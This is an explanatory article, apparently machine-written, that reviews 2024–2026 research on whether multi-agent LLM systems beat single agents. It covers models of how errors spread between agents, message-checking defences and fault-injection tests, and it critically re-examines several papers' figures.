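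Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it was written from. An agent with the full context could write the message itself and then do whatever the receiver would have done, so at its best it can do at least as well as the receiver.

The theorem compares the best possible uses of the two texts, but a real model may use a short message better than a long context. It also doesn't apply when the receiving agent finds new information, for example by running the code or opening another document. *PACE* (2026) pools hundreds of experimental comparisons and finds that multi-agent systems do slightly worse on average than one agent that makes several attempts, but better when each agent has very little room to reason.

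The advantage of several agents may also be shrinking. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took tasks for which earlier papers had reported ChatGPT results and repeated them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer Google model. The table shows accuracy with one agent and with several. The share of errors removed is calculated from those scores.

| Task | ChatGPT, one agent and several | Errors removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent and several | Errors removed |
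|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 63% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 31% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 33% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77%, 85% | 35% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 13% |

A stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct, so some fall in the gain was inevitable. But the extra agents also removed a smaller share of the errors that remained. (For HumanEval, the paper prints the older gain as 10.7 points, although its own scores differ by 20.7.)

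The comparison is imprecise. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original gain with the framework they used for MBPP, so they rewrote its prompts and removed its testing agent. Their smallest differences may also be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, one agent scores higher than several on the school mathematics problems, by 94.0% to 93.6%.

Several agents still did clearly better than one on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, answering 38.3% of problems correctly compared with 25.0%. They also used about 220 times as much input text and 11 times as much output. The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is almost two years old, so the result is more useful as a hint that extra agents help on hard problems than as a guide to which problems are hard today.

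Gao and colleagues examined individual cases in which a group failed where one agent succeeded. In a programming task, other agents raised so many unlikely cases that the agent writing the code made mistakes. In a mathematics discussion, one agent reached the correct answer, 55. The agent that summarised the round reported only that the results were inconsistent, and in the next round the first agent changed its answer to 28. The summary had left out the working behind the correct answer, a loss of information that the data processing inequality allows.

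### What a single agent lacks

A single agent has nobody to check it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls it a single point of failure. The agent can review its own output, but it uses the same context and mistaken assumptions that led to the error.

A single agent's context is also limited. Yan admitted in 2025 that a long enough task would overflow it, and suggested using a separate model to compress the history into key details and decisions. But an agent that relies on this summary can lose information from its own past, just as a group loses information when its members condense what they know into messages.

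Ten months later, Cognition changed its advice. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan reports that some multi-agent designs now work in practice, as long as only one agent makes changes and the others contribute advice or checks. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

The review works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coding agent's context, which is an exception to Yan's earlier rule about sharing everything. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and may question an instruction that the coding agent simply followed, such as a user's request for an insecure design. It also has much less text to work from than the coding agent, which has spent hours filling its context.

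Yan is not very worried that both agents may run on the same model, reasoning that their behaviour depends mostly on context and that any bias left over from training is probably small. The bug counts can't confirm this because they leave out bugs both agents missed. Cognition also sells both products.

Cognition's managing agents often acted as if the agents under them had information they had never been given, and agents passed discoveries on to others only when developers did extra work to make this happen. Yan still considers loose networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". But dividing the work suitably can bring large gains. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a task with a lot of context on which a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed groups of agents failed.

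Gao and colleagues suggest using both designs. A single agent tries the task first, and the system uses several agents only if the first answer fails a check. This beat either design alone on most of their tasks, but it needs a check that can recognise a wrong answer, which is often the hardest part to provide.

### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept using a reviewer that works separately, or taking a vote among agents that never see one another's answers. In fact, the single agent with several attempts in *PACE*'s comparison is close to what Li and colleagues called "more agents". The two sides disagree mainly about what happens when agents build on one another's work or try to persuade one another, and about how independent the agents' judgements are.

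They disagree on four questions. Do errors grow as they pass between agents, or do the receivers catch them? Do different models fail on the same inputs, which would weaken both voting and review? Does discussion correct wrong answers more often than it makes right ones wrong? Can tests before deployment reveal the failures that appear only when agents interact? If they can, an organisation could keep the useful connections and remove the harmful ones without first having to learn in use which are which.

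## Whether an error grows or dies out as it passes between agents

In the story of the misread sales chart, every agent that received the false figure built on it. A real agent might question or correct such a figure. How far an error spreads depends on how often agents accept wrong messages and how many agents read each one. Some researchers model an error's spread as that of a disease through a network. Others measure how strongly each agent reacts to a corrupted input and calculate the combined effect.

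### Spread as an epidemic

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow one false claim at a time, such as a wrong statement about which software library a project needs. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim as true or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count.

A study can mistake correction for spread if it counts agents' reports of their teammates' errors as new errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which an automated judge had done this. In the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and some of them had false details, such as the wrong destination.

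Xie and colleagues' model works in rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. An agent that holds it drops it before the next round with probability δ, the recovery rate. Each neighbour that holds the claim has a probability β of getting an agent without it to adopt it. This gives the update rule

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

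The first term is the probability that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the probability that it didn't hold the claim and then adopted it. The symbol ∏ multiplies the chances that each neighbour *j* fails to pass the claim on, so one minus this product is the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds.

When hardly any agent holds the claim, we can ignore the chance that two neighbours pass it to the same agent at once. Adoption then changes by a roughly constant factor each round,

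1 − δ + βρ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. The claim spreads at first if this factor is above 1, which means that βρ > δ.

The spectral radius measures how fast messages would multiply if every agent forwarded each message to all its readers. In a fully connected group of four agents, each copy becomes three in the next round, so the radius is 3. In a group with a hub and four workers, one copy at the hub becomes four at the workers, and each worker then sends one back. Copies quadruple every two rounds, or double each round on average, so the radius is 2.

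For fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. In a group of four, the growth factor would be 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3, or about 2.1, so the number of agents holding the claim would roughly double each round at first. If one agent starts with the claim, then under the full rule the expected share holding it rises from 25% to 52%, then 76%, then 89%. Growth slows because fewer agents remain to adopt the claim.

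The estimates come from groups of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds. The table lists the estimates for each topology, with the radius and growth factor calculated from them.

| Topology | β | δ | Spectral radius | Early growth factor | Final share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.3 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |
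| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7 | 0.98 to 2.5 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.5 | 98% |

The third topology has a range because Xie and colleagues added each link back at random, with a probability of 30%.

### Why the growth condition misses chains

The one-way chain doesn't fit the condition. Each agent writes only to the next, so a forwarded message stops at the last agent and copies never circulate. The radius ρ is therefore 0, and βρ can't exceed δ however readily the agents accept what they read. The condition implies that the claim should never spread widely, yet it reached 92% of the agents.

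The condition describes growth that continues as messages circulate, but messages in a chain don't circulate. The risk in a chain depends on the chance that the claim survives every link. With β at 0.92 and one attempt per link, a claim that starts with the first agent would reach the fifth 72% of the time (0.92⁴). Unlike the shortcut, the full update rule can represent this. A developer who relied on the shortcut would conclude that the misread sales chart was harmless, because the supply-chain agents in that story pass their work in one direction.

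### What the estimates measure

In the experiment behind the table, the "claim" was a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the exact codeword. This makes adoption easy to detect, but a codeword can't be false, so an agent has no reason to reject it. The low recovery rates therefore show how persistently agents repeat text, not how rarely they correct mistakes.

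The model's close fit to the data is also weak evidence. For each topology, Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to four points on a curve, averaged over 20 trials. They started every agent in the model at the average level observed after the first round, so the model doesn't account for where the codeword began.

Xie and colleagues also estimated these rates from meaningful false claims. With four agents in AutoGen, a framework in which all agents share one conversation, β was 0.26 and the recovery rate, δ, was 0.10. That gives a growth factor of about 1.7, and the claim reached 76% of the agents. Another fit to AutoGen runs put δ at only 0.002, so the recovery rate is very uncertain. When δ is close to zero, almost any network with a loop meets the growth condition, even if agents seldom accept what they read. They describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis and not a calibrated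 predictor of risk.

Another test used a more realistic error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The notice was in the instructions of the agent where work entered the system. The test covered six frameworks, with three or four agents each. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% did on average. Reviewer agents didn't reliably stop the spread, but a notice like this is hard to question without checking the data source itself.

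In the two frameworks with a hub, an error that began with the managing agent reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, a six- to tenfold difference. For a hub with three workers, the early-growth calculation predicts that an error starting at the hub will grow only about 1.7 times as large as one starting at a worker. One likely reason for the gap is that the model gives every link the same β, whereas a worker may follow a manager's instruction more readily than a manager accepts a worker's report. In LangGraph, the supervisor also chooses which worker acts next, so it might never call on the worker with the error.

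Intervening later left more work to undo. Agents had produced about one round of work based on the error by step 2, and almost four by step 6. This increase follows almost automatically from waiting longer, and it doesn't show whether agents become harder to persuade.

The model's biggest omission is that correct answers don't spread between agents as the false claim does. An agent recovers at the same rate whether all its neighbours have the right answer or none do. The model has no separate term for agents correcting one another, which is the main benefit that supporters of connected systems expect.

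### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues used the model to design a defence that checks messages between agents. It breaks each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence returns the message to its sender to be rewritten, along with the conflicting evidence.

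Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The fastest version passes these on with a warning but does not add them to the confirmed record. The balanced version checks them only when they come from influential agents, such as one that summarises everyone's work. The strict version checks them all, using outside evidence and a language model.

The table shows average results when the researchers inserted a false claim, compared with asking each agent to review its own messages. A result is usable if it completes the task and doesn't contain the false claim.

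| Method | Results free of the false claim | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Fast checking | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced checking | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Strict checking | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The paper's summary says this prevented final spread in at least 89% of runs, but 89% is the average for the fast version. In one LangGraph setting, that version succeeded 58% of the time, and in another, each of the three versions succeeded 77% of the time. Strict checking succeeded five percentage points more often than fast checking but used almost three times as many tokens.

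Detecting a false claim apparently does very little if the receiving agent is free to ignore the warning. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that blocks messages and sends them back, only 3% of results were free of the claim, compared with 2% with no defence.

In AutoGen, the defence reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05. The estimated recovery rate also dropped to zero, so the growth factor was still about 1.15. Under the model, the claim would have kept spreading slowly in longer runs. The checks also relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves. A company would need an equally good source of correct facts, which it won't have for many tasks.

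### Following a change through a workflow

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a model, REPA, from the behaviour of individual agents. REPA uses pairs of runs on the same question, changing only whether the information is corrupted. A separate language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. Yu and colleagues use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. They can then predict the change in the final answer by using each agent's predicted output as part of the next agent's input.

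A simplified version has one number per agent. If each agent passes on 80% of any change in its input, a change of 1 shrinks to 0.33 after five agents in a row (0.8⁵). If each agent instead reads two earlier agents, both affected by the error, and passes on 60% of the change from each, the two effects add up to 1.2 and the change grows by 20% at every stage. An initial change of 0.1 would reach about 0.25 after five stages. With only one of the two sources, the error would have faded. The numbers can't go above 1, so growth has to level off.

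REPA replaces the single number with a small table of numbers, because it scores four kinds of change: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source material and irrelevant content. The table allows for an error of one kind turning into another. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by adding up the contributions from every route through the workflow. If agents work in several rounds, it treats each round as a new set of agents, so no route loops back on itself. REPA can therefore handle the one-way chain that the spectral radius can't describe.

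A difference between the corrupted run and the normal run is not always an error. If the normal run was wrong, the corrupted run might be less wrong. Yu and colleagues used separate scores for the severity of errors to help tell these cases apart.

The tests of REPA covered six workflows: a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, repeated feedback and a mesh (a densely connected group). The agents ran on three models from Alibaba's Qwen family and answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 means it put the test conditions in the right order and 0 means no relationship. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47.

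REPA was much weaker at predicting the size of an effect. On scores between 0 and 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. It can help a developer identify which of several designs is most sensitive to errors, but not estimate how much damage to expect. The model that scored the changes also received details of the inserted error, with an instruction not to treat them as evidence. Those details may still have biased it towards finding changes.

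Yu and colleagues also measured the effect on correct answers, which gives clearer evidence about spread. A factual error in the input that the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. An error in only one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Most errors at a single agent therefore didn't change whether the final answer was right, perhaps partly because many answers were already wrong. In the mesh, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 38% of questions correctly without an inserted error, and 8% when all the agents read the error.

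### Finding the weak agent

An organisation could use such measurements to decide where to add a check. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled an agent and then tried to identify it. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was correct 43% of the time. REPA, which also subtracts the change an agent inherited from earlier agents, was correct 77% of the time. In a related test, disabling agents reduced accuracy to about 17%. Restoring only the agent that REPA picked raised it to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

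The researchers then used REPA to decide which agent should receive extra evidence. A search program retrieved passages from a collection of documents and gave them to that agent. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over a system without the passages, and used 16% more tokens. Giving the passages to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and gave lower accuracy on all three models.

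Compared with REPA's choice, giving them to every agent raised accuracy by 2 points on one model, lowered it by 4 points on another, and raised it by a larger margin on the third. REPA's choice used 55% to 60% as many tokens. The tests show that one well-placed source of evidence can improve a system generally, but they had no inserted errors, so they don't measure how well it stops a cascade.

For wider testing, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10, ten sets of questions with supporting texts, 1,500 questions in all. Seven sets each cover one subject, such as the Roman Empire, DNA or blockchain, and three come from existing collections of questions that need several facts to answer. On the 14-billion-parameter model, REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the sets, ranging from 0.50 to 0.93. Its average error in predicting the size of a change ranged from 0.02 for DNA to 0.49 on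 the worst set. Measurements on one subject are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on another, even with the same agents.

### Corrections and new mistakes

An agent can also receive a correct message and replace it with a wrong answer. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) point out that in PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method for estimating the risk of errors, an agent's risk can't fall when the sender becomes more likely to be wrong, if the agent accepts messages as readily as before. In reality, the risk might fall because a sender's obvious mistake prompts the receiver to check more carefully.

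Their alternative uses the messages that agents actually exchanged. For each exchange, it estimates one effect if the sender was right and another if the sender was wrong, then weights the two by the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. Ganguly and colleagues tested this on four-agent systems running on very small Qwen3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured the chance that a method would rate a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new method improved this by about 0.05 on average. The gain is modest, and the method works only after the receiver has answered, but the results suggest that the exchange contains useful information that the receiver's own text lacks.

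A small calculation shows why both effects matter. Suppose that an agent ends up wrong 60% of the time after a wrong message and 5% of the time after a right one. If 20% of messages are wrong at the start of a chain, the share falls to 16% after one agent (0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%) and then to 14%. If only 5% are wrong at the start, the share rises to 8% and then to 9%. In both cases it approaches 11%, the level at which agents introduce errors as fast as they correct them. In general, if the two probabilities are a and b, this level is

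b / (1 − a + b).

The same agents can therefore improve poor work and spoil good work, but the influence of any particular error fades. After one step, a chain that started with a wrong message is 55 percentage points more likely to be wrong than one that started with a right message. After five steps, the difference is 5 points (0.55⁵). Inserting an error and tracking whether it disappears measures this difference, but it can miss a rise in the overall error rate if the new mistakes that agents make along the way aren't counted.

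### A chain in which errors declined

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured errors that arose naturally. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each one for factual inconsistency, using reference facts and a language model as judge.

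In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next.

| Change in a claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still wrong | 21.3% |
| Weakened, with a lower error score | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Right, but then distorted or removed | 3.8% |
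| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them. But factual accuracy, scored separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower its error score by deleting doubtful statements or making them vaguer, which may also remove correct details.

The order of the models makes the main result harder to interpret. The published average scores for GPT-5.3 and Llama exactly match the averages for first and third agents, respectively, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Llama's way of writing rather than from correcting earlier work.

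A separate test varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3's error score was about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, after reading the other models' answers. That reduction is only a little more than half of the 0.15 reduction in the main result. With Llama last, the final error score was 0.263 or 0.271.

These chains began with a high error score, so we would expect the score to fall, based on the calculation above. Jamshidi and colleagues propose an equation of the same general form, in which the score eventually settles at a fixed level. The longest chains they report results for have only three agents, too few to show where that level lies or whether errors would increase in a chain that began with better answers.

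### Errors in an agent's own context

An agent can also pass errors to itself, because it reads its own earlier work. An earlier error can cause a later one by being carried forward or by making new mistakes more likely. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which models made more mistakes when their record contained mistakes, helps to separate the two. The researchers marked each step by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The extra mistakes were therefore new ones rather than old ones carried forward.

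Even models of more than 200 billion parameters got worse as the record filled with errors, although they were almost perfect after 100 turns when the record was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, while telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

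The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Newer agents may not get the same benefit in real work, where a mistake often changes the situation. A wrong running total doesn't make the next sum any harder, but an agent that misdiagnoses a software bug will go on to edit the wrong file, however carefully it reasons about each edit.

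In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by single agents on software, computer-use and scientific tasks. The agents ran on several families of recent models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In the software and computer-use runs, where every step had a label, a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

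The ratio probably overstates how much one error causes the next, because the comparison mixes hard and easy tasks, and a hard task can produce several wrong steps in a row even if none of them leads to another. A controlled experiment like Sinha and colleagues' avoids this problem but uses a much simpler task.

Whether agents recovered from an error depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, but not on the software that ran the agent. In software engineering, agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback, such as error messages. In computer use, agents noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback to help them recover. Planning may also help. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked several steps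 ahead and compared the likely results recovered consistently.

Another agent reading the record may not find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to identify the first wrong step in a run. The best result was 26.8% for software tasks and 32.3% for computer use. A much smaller model trained for this purpose did better. When it chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on a set of computer-use tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Noticing errors seems to be partly a separate skill, which a model that is good at the work may lack.

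### When errors fade

Errors are most likely to fade when the receiving agent has something besides the message to rely on. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error at one agent did little damage while the others still had the correct text, but an error in the text they all read did a great deal of damage. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study recovered because their environment gave them evidence that they were wrong. Agents that received an outdated notice about a data source had nothing to compare it with, and the notice spread almost everywhere.

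Whether an error grows also depends on how many of an agent's sources repeat it. An agent that reads one wrong message and two independent correct ones has a reason to check, but if all three repeat the same mistake, the agent has three apparent reasons to believe it. Xie and colleagues' model treats each such neighbour as a separate chance to persuade the agent, and in REPA the neighbours' effects add up. In both models, an error can grow even if the agents are not especially gullible.

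We don't yet know how often leading models pass on one another's errors during real work. The experiments that track errors between agents mostly use small or older models, short chains or artificial messages, while Rahman and colleagues' evidence on newer models concerns single agents. Better models may not solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones lie deeper in the reasoning, where a model without outside feedback is especially bad at finding them. If so, experiments that plant obvious mistakes would overstate how well these models resist cascades.

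For a convincing test, researchers would collect mistakes that leading models have made, along with a corrected version of each. They would give the same receiving agent the wrong message in one run, the corrected message in another and no message in a third, then measure how often it adopts an error, corrects one, or turns a right answer into a wrong one. They would run the test both with and without giving the agent access to the original source, since that access seems to matter so much.

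They would then need to connect the agents in workflows long enough for the error rate to settle, and check both the intermediate messages and the finished work. From these they would estimate the average number of further errors that one wrong message causes among all the agents that read it. Cascades will tend to die out if this number stays below one at every stage, but if it is above one, the error will spread until something outside the group contradicts it or no agents are left to adopt it.

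## Which arrangements of agents contain errors

A developer who can't prevent agents' mistakes can still decide which other agents receive them. The agents might send all messages through an orchestrator, all read one another's work, or work separately until the end. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements using the same prompts and tools. The revised paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of five arrangements and one of six sets of tasks.

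A single agent was the baseline. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the system merged their outputs. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directed three agents for up to five rounds. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debated one another's work for three rounds. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator and also let the agents exchange some messages directly.

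The table shows success rates on four of the six sets of tasks, with each team's change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (about +57%) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
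| Planning in a game (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object in the video game *Minecraft*. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Financial questions are easier to divide, because separate agents can study a company's revenue, costs and competitors before the team combines their findings.

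Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same computing budget, but the budgets don't look closely matched. According to the appendix, a single agent could take up to 10 steps, while the three agents under an orchestrator could take up to 45 between them. Centralised teams also succeeded about as often overall as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The loss on PlanCraft is more striking because the teams did worse despite the extra computation.

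### When a single agent is good enough

Teams helped less on tasks that a single agent could already do. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents tended to make results worse when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

Their results on the other two sets of tasks, which involved fixing software and using a command line, fit this pattern. In eight cases a single agent solved more than 45% of the tasks, and the best of the four teams beat it in only one. In nine cases it solved fewer than 45%, and the best team beat it every time. Each result is based on only 20 tasks. Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams also favours the teams, so their poor record above 45% is more convincing than their good record below it.

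Kim and colleagues call the falling benefit their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term that remains significant after every correction shows only that teams score higher where single agents score higher. A different term represents the falling benefit, and its p-value (the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong by chance) rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when they accounted for similarity among results from the same set of tasks.

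The threshold also depends on the model. A task that needs a team of agents today may not need one with a better model, which is consistent with the shrinking gains Gao and colleagues found.

### How well the results predict a new case

Kim and colleagues used their results to fit an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The equation explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on configurations left out of the fitting. An earlier version, based on four sets of tasks, had explained 51%.

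The equation was much better at ranking arrangements. It identified the best of the five for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice. But these configurations came from kinds of task the equation had already covered, and it predicted success rates poorly on new kinds.

The results were less encouraging for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would do best at web research, with 56% success. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with each model. The equation can help developers choose which arrangements to test, but it can't replace testing.

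### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, an article for Google's research blog, reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised systems amplified them 4.4 times. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They attributed the lower figure to the orchestrator, which acts as a "validation bottleneck" and catches errors on the way.

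Neither figure can be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent rate. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

A bound in Banu (2026), *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that *n* agents each do one part of a job, that each makes an error with probability *p*, and that any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the job fails with probability

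1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The right-hand side adds up the agents' separate chances of error, so it counts cases with two or more errors more than once and is never too low. The job therefore fails at most *n* times as often as one agent does. With three agents and a 10% error rate, it fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but Kim and colleagues' standard teams had three.

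If a central checker catches a share *d* of the errors, the bound falls to n(1 − d). For three agents, the bound can't exceed 3 even if the checker catches nothing, so 4.4 is also too high. Banu accepts that the published figures don't fit the formula literally and uses them only to support ranking centralised teams ahead of independent ones.

The bound compares three agents doing three parts with one agent doing one part. A single agent that did all three parts at the same error rate would also fail 27.1% of the time. Splitting the work causes extra failures only if it makes each part harder, for example by removing context, and the bound doesn't account for that. The limit of 1.87 is the stronger test because it comes directly from the measured failure rates.

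The confusion comes from the paper's definitions. An earlier version defined amplification as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's. In the revised version, Kim and colleagues keep the numbers but call them "trace-level" amplification. They estimate this from the tokens in the agents' execution records and intend it to show how coordination failures compound as agents interact. The ratio of error rates is now a separate, "task-level" measure. A figure based on tokens is probably closer to the amount of work that goes wrong than to the chance of a wrong answer.

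The figure 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. Independent agents send one another no messages, so a mistake can't cascade between them. Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for this arrangement, yet it has the highest amplification.

The same paper contains more useful figures on factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents. The other three arrangements, in which an orchestrator or other agents check the work, made 22.7% fewer than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. For every 100 factual errors by a single agent, independent teams would therefore make about 105 and teams with checks about 77. That is a reduction of roughly a quarter, whereas the fall from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests three-quarters.

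Central coordination helped most with keeping track of information. The rate at which agents failed to use something already established was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated pattern of messages, had the most coordination failures, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

### Tests with faulty agents

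Kim and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally, so they couldn't control where an error began. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so it would make subtle mistakes or changed its messages directly. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

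Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems (where agents talk as equals) and 23.7% in linear chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can choose between them. However, the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies under the two methods, which can't average 5.5%.

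The comparison doesn't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of having a second answer available. In one hierarchical system, a judge heard two debaters, only one of whom was faulty. In the chains, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code, so later agents had no alternative version to choose.

Chains can also become much better at containing errors without being reorganized as hierarchies. In one programming chain, a faulty coder reduced success from 76.2% to 43.3%. When Huang and colleagues told the agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector to correct messages, success rose to 75.0%.

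Later tests consistently show that chains are fragile, but their results for hierarchies conflict. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran systems more than 29,000 times, inserting faults such as lost, incomplete or corrupted messages. Under these faults, flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, while chains completed 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

Almost all of the flat systems' advantage came from one stage, when an agent passed its evidence to the agent that would check it or decide. If that message never arrived, flat systems succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than either alternative, mainly because the evidence could still arrive by another route. Faults at the two earlier stages made almost no difference to the ranking. In matched cases, switching to a flat system turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for less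 than 5%.

The two studies inserted different faults. Agents in Huang and colleagues' tests received wrong content, and an agent that saw two versions could reject one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, messages often failed to deliver the correct content, and a hierarchy with only one route to the top had no other source for it.

Another 2026 test, MAS-FIRE by Jia and colleagues, suggests that feedback helps contain faults. Designs that let agents revise earlier work in response to later results neutralised over 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Stronger models were not always more robust.

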